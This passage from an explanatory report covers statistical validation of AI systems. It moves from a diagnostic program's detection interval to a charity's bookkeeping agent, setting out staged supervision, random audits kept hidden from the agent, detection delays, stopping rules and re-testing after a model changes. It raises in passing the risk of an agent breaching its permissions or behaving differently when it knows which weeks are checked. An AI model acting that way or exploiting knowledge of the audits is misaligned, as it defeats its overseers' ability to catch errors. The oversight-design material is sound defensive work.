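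The 95% interval for the first figure ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true detection rate could be a little below the target. Missing about one case in eight would be unacceptable if patients were never examined again. But the disease usually develops slowly, and patients the program clears are told to come back in a year, which lowers the expected harm from an error. Patients it flags go to a specialist. The FDA authorised the program only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease and for use with a particular camera.

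### Withdrawing supervision in stages

Test weeks never match real ones exactly, so the charity should still reduce supervision gradually after an agent passes. It might use these stages, and the conditions for moving to the next one are invented examples.

| Stage | The bookkeeper's work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Keeps the ledger herself and compares it with the agent's version | No wrong week in 13 |
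| Full review | Checks every week of the agent's entries | At most one wrong week in 26, before her corrections |
| Partial review | Checks one week in four, chosen at random, and every large entry | At most one wrong week in 13 checked |
| Audit | Checks one week in ten, chosen at random | None, because audits continue as long as the agent does |

These live stages are too short to replace the 315 test weeks. Thirteen clean weeks alone show only that the failure rate is below about 21%. But they can reveal a problem that the test left out, such as a bank feed that arrives late. As in the supervised test, the charity should count the errors in the ledger as it stood before the bookkeeper checked it. Nothing in the agent's instructions or files should reveal which weeks she will check.

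At each stage, it also takes longer to notice that the agent has got worse. If its failure rate rose to 10%, weekly checks would find a bad week after ten weeks on average. Finding one would take 40 weeks if only one week in four were checked, and almost two years if one in ten were. A cheap automatic check that runs every week, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement, can catch some failures much sooner.

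The charity should write its stopping rules before the first stage, before anyone has a reason to explain a failure away. It could switch the agent off at once if the agent breaches its permissions. For ordinary errors, the rule might be to return to full review after two wrong weeks in a block of 20 checked weeks. An agent that gets 2% of weeks wrong would trigger this rule in about 6% of blocks, and one that gets 10% wrong would trigger it in about 61%. The rule works only if somebody can still review the accounts, so the charity needs to make sure that the bookkeeper, or someone else who knows them, stays in practice at reviewing them.

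All this evidence applies to the system that produced it. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini as observing that inferring safety from a clean record assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A change in testing can also change the result. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and testing software in January, its estimate of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rose from 27 to 42 minutes, although the model was the same.

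A new model, a new harness or a new kind of work, such as a first grant in a foreign currency, therefore resets the count of clean runs to zero. The charity should return to full review and repeat the whole test on new weeks. For a small change, it might first run the agent on 30 weeks chosen to test what changed. A failure would be a good reason to undo the change. But 30 clean weeks would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, so the bookkeeper should keep checking every week until the agent passes the full test again.
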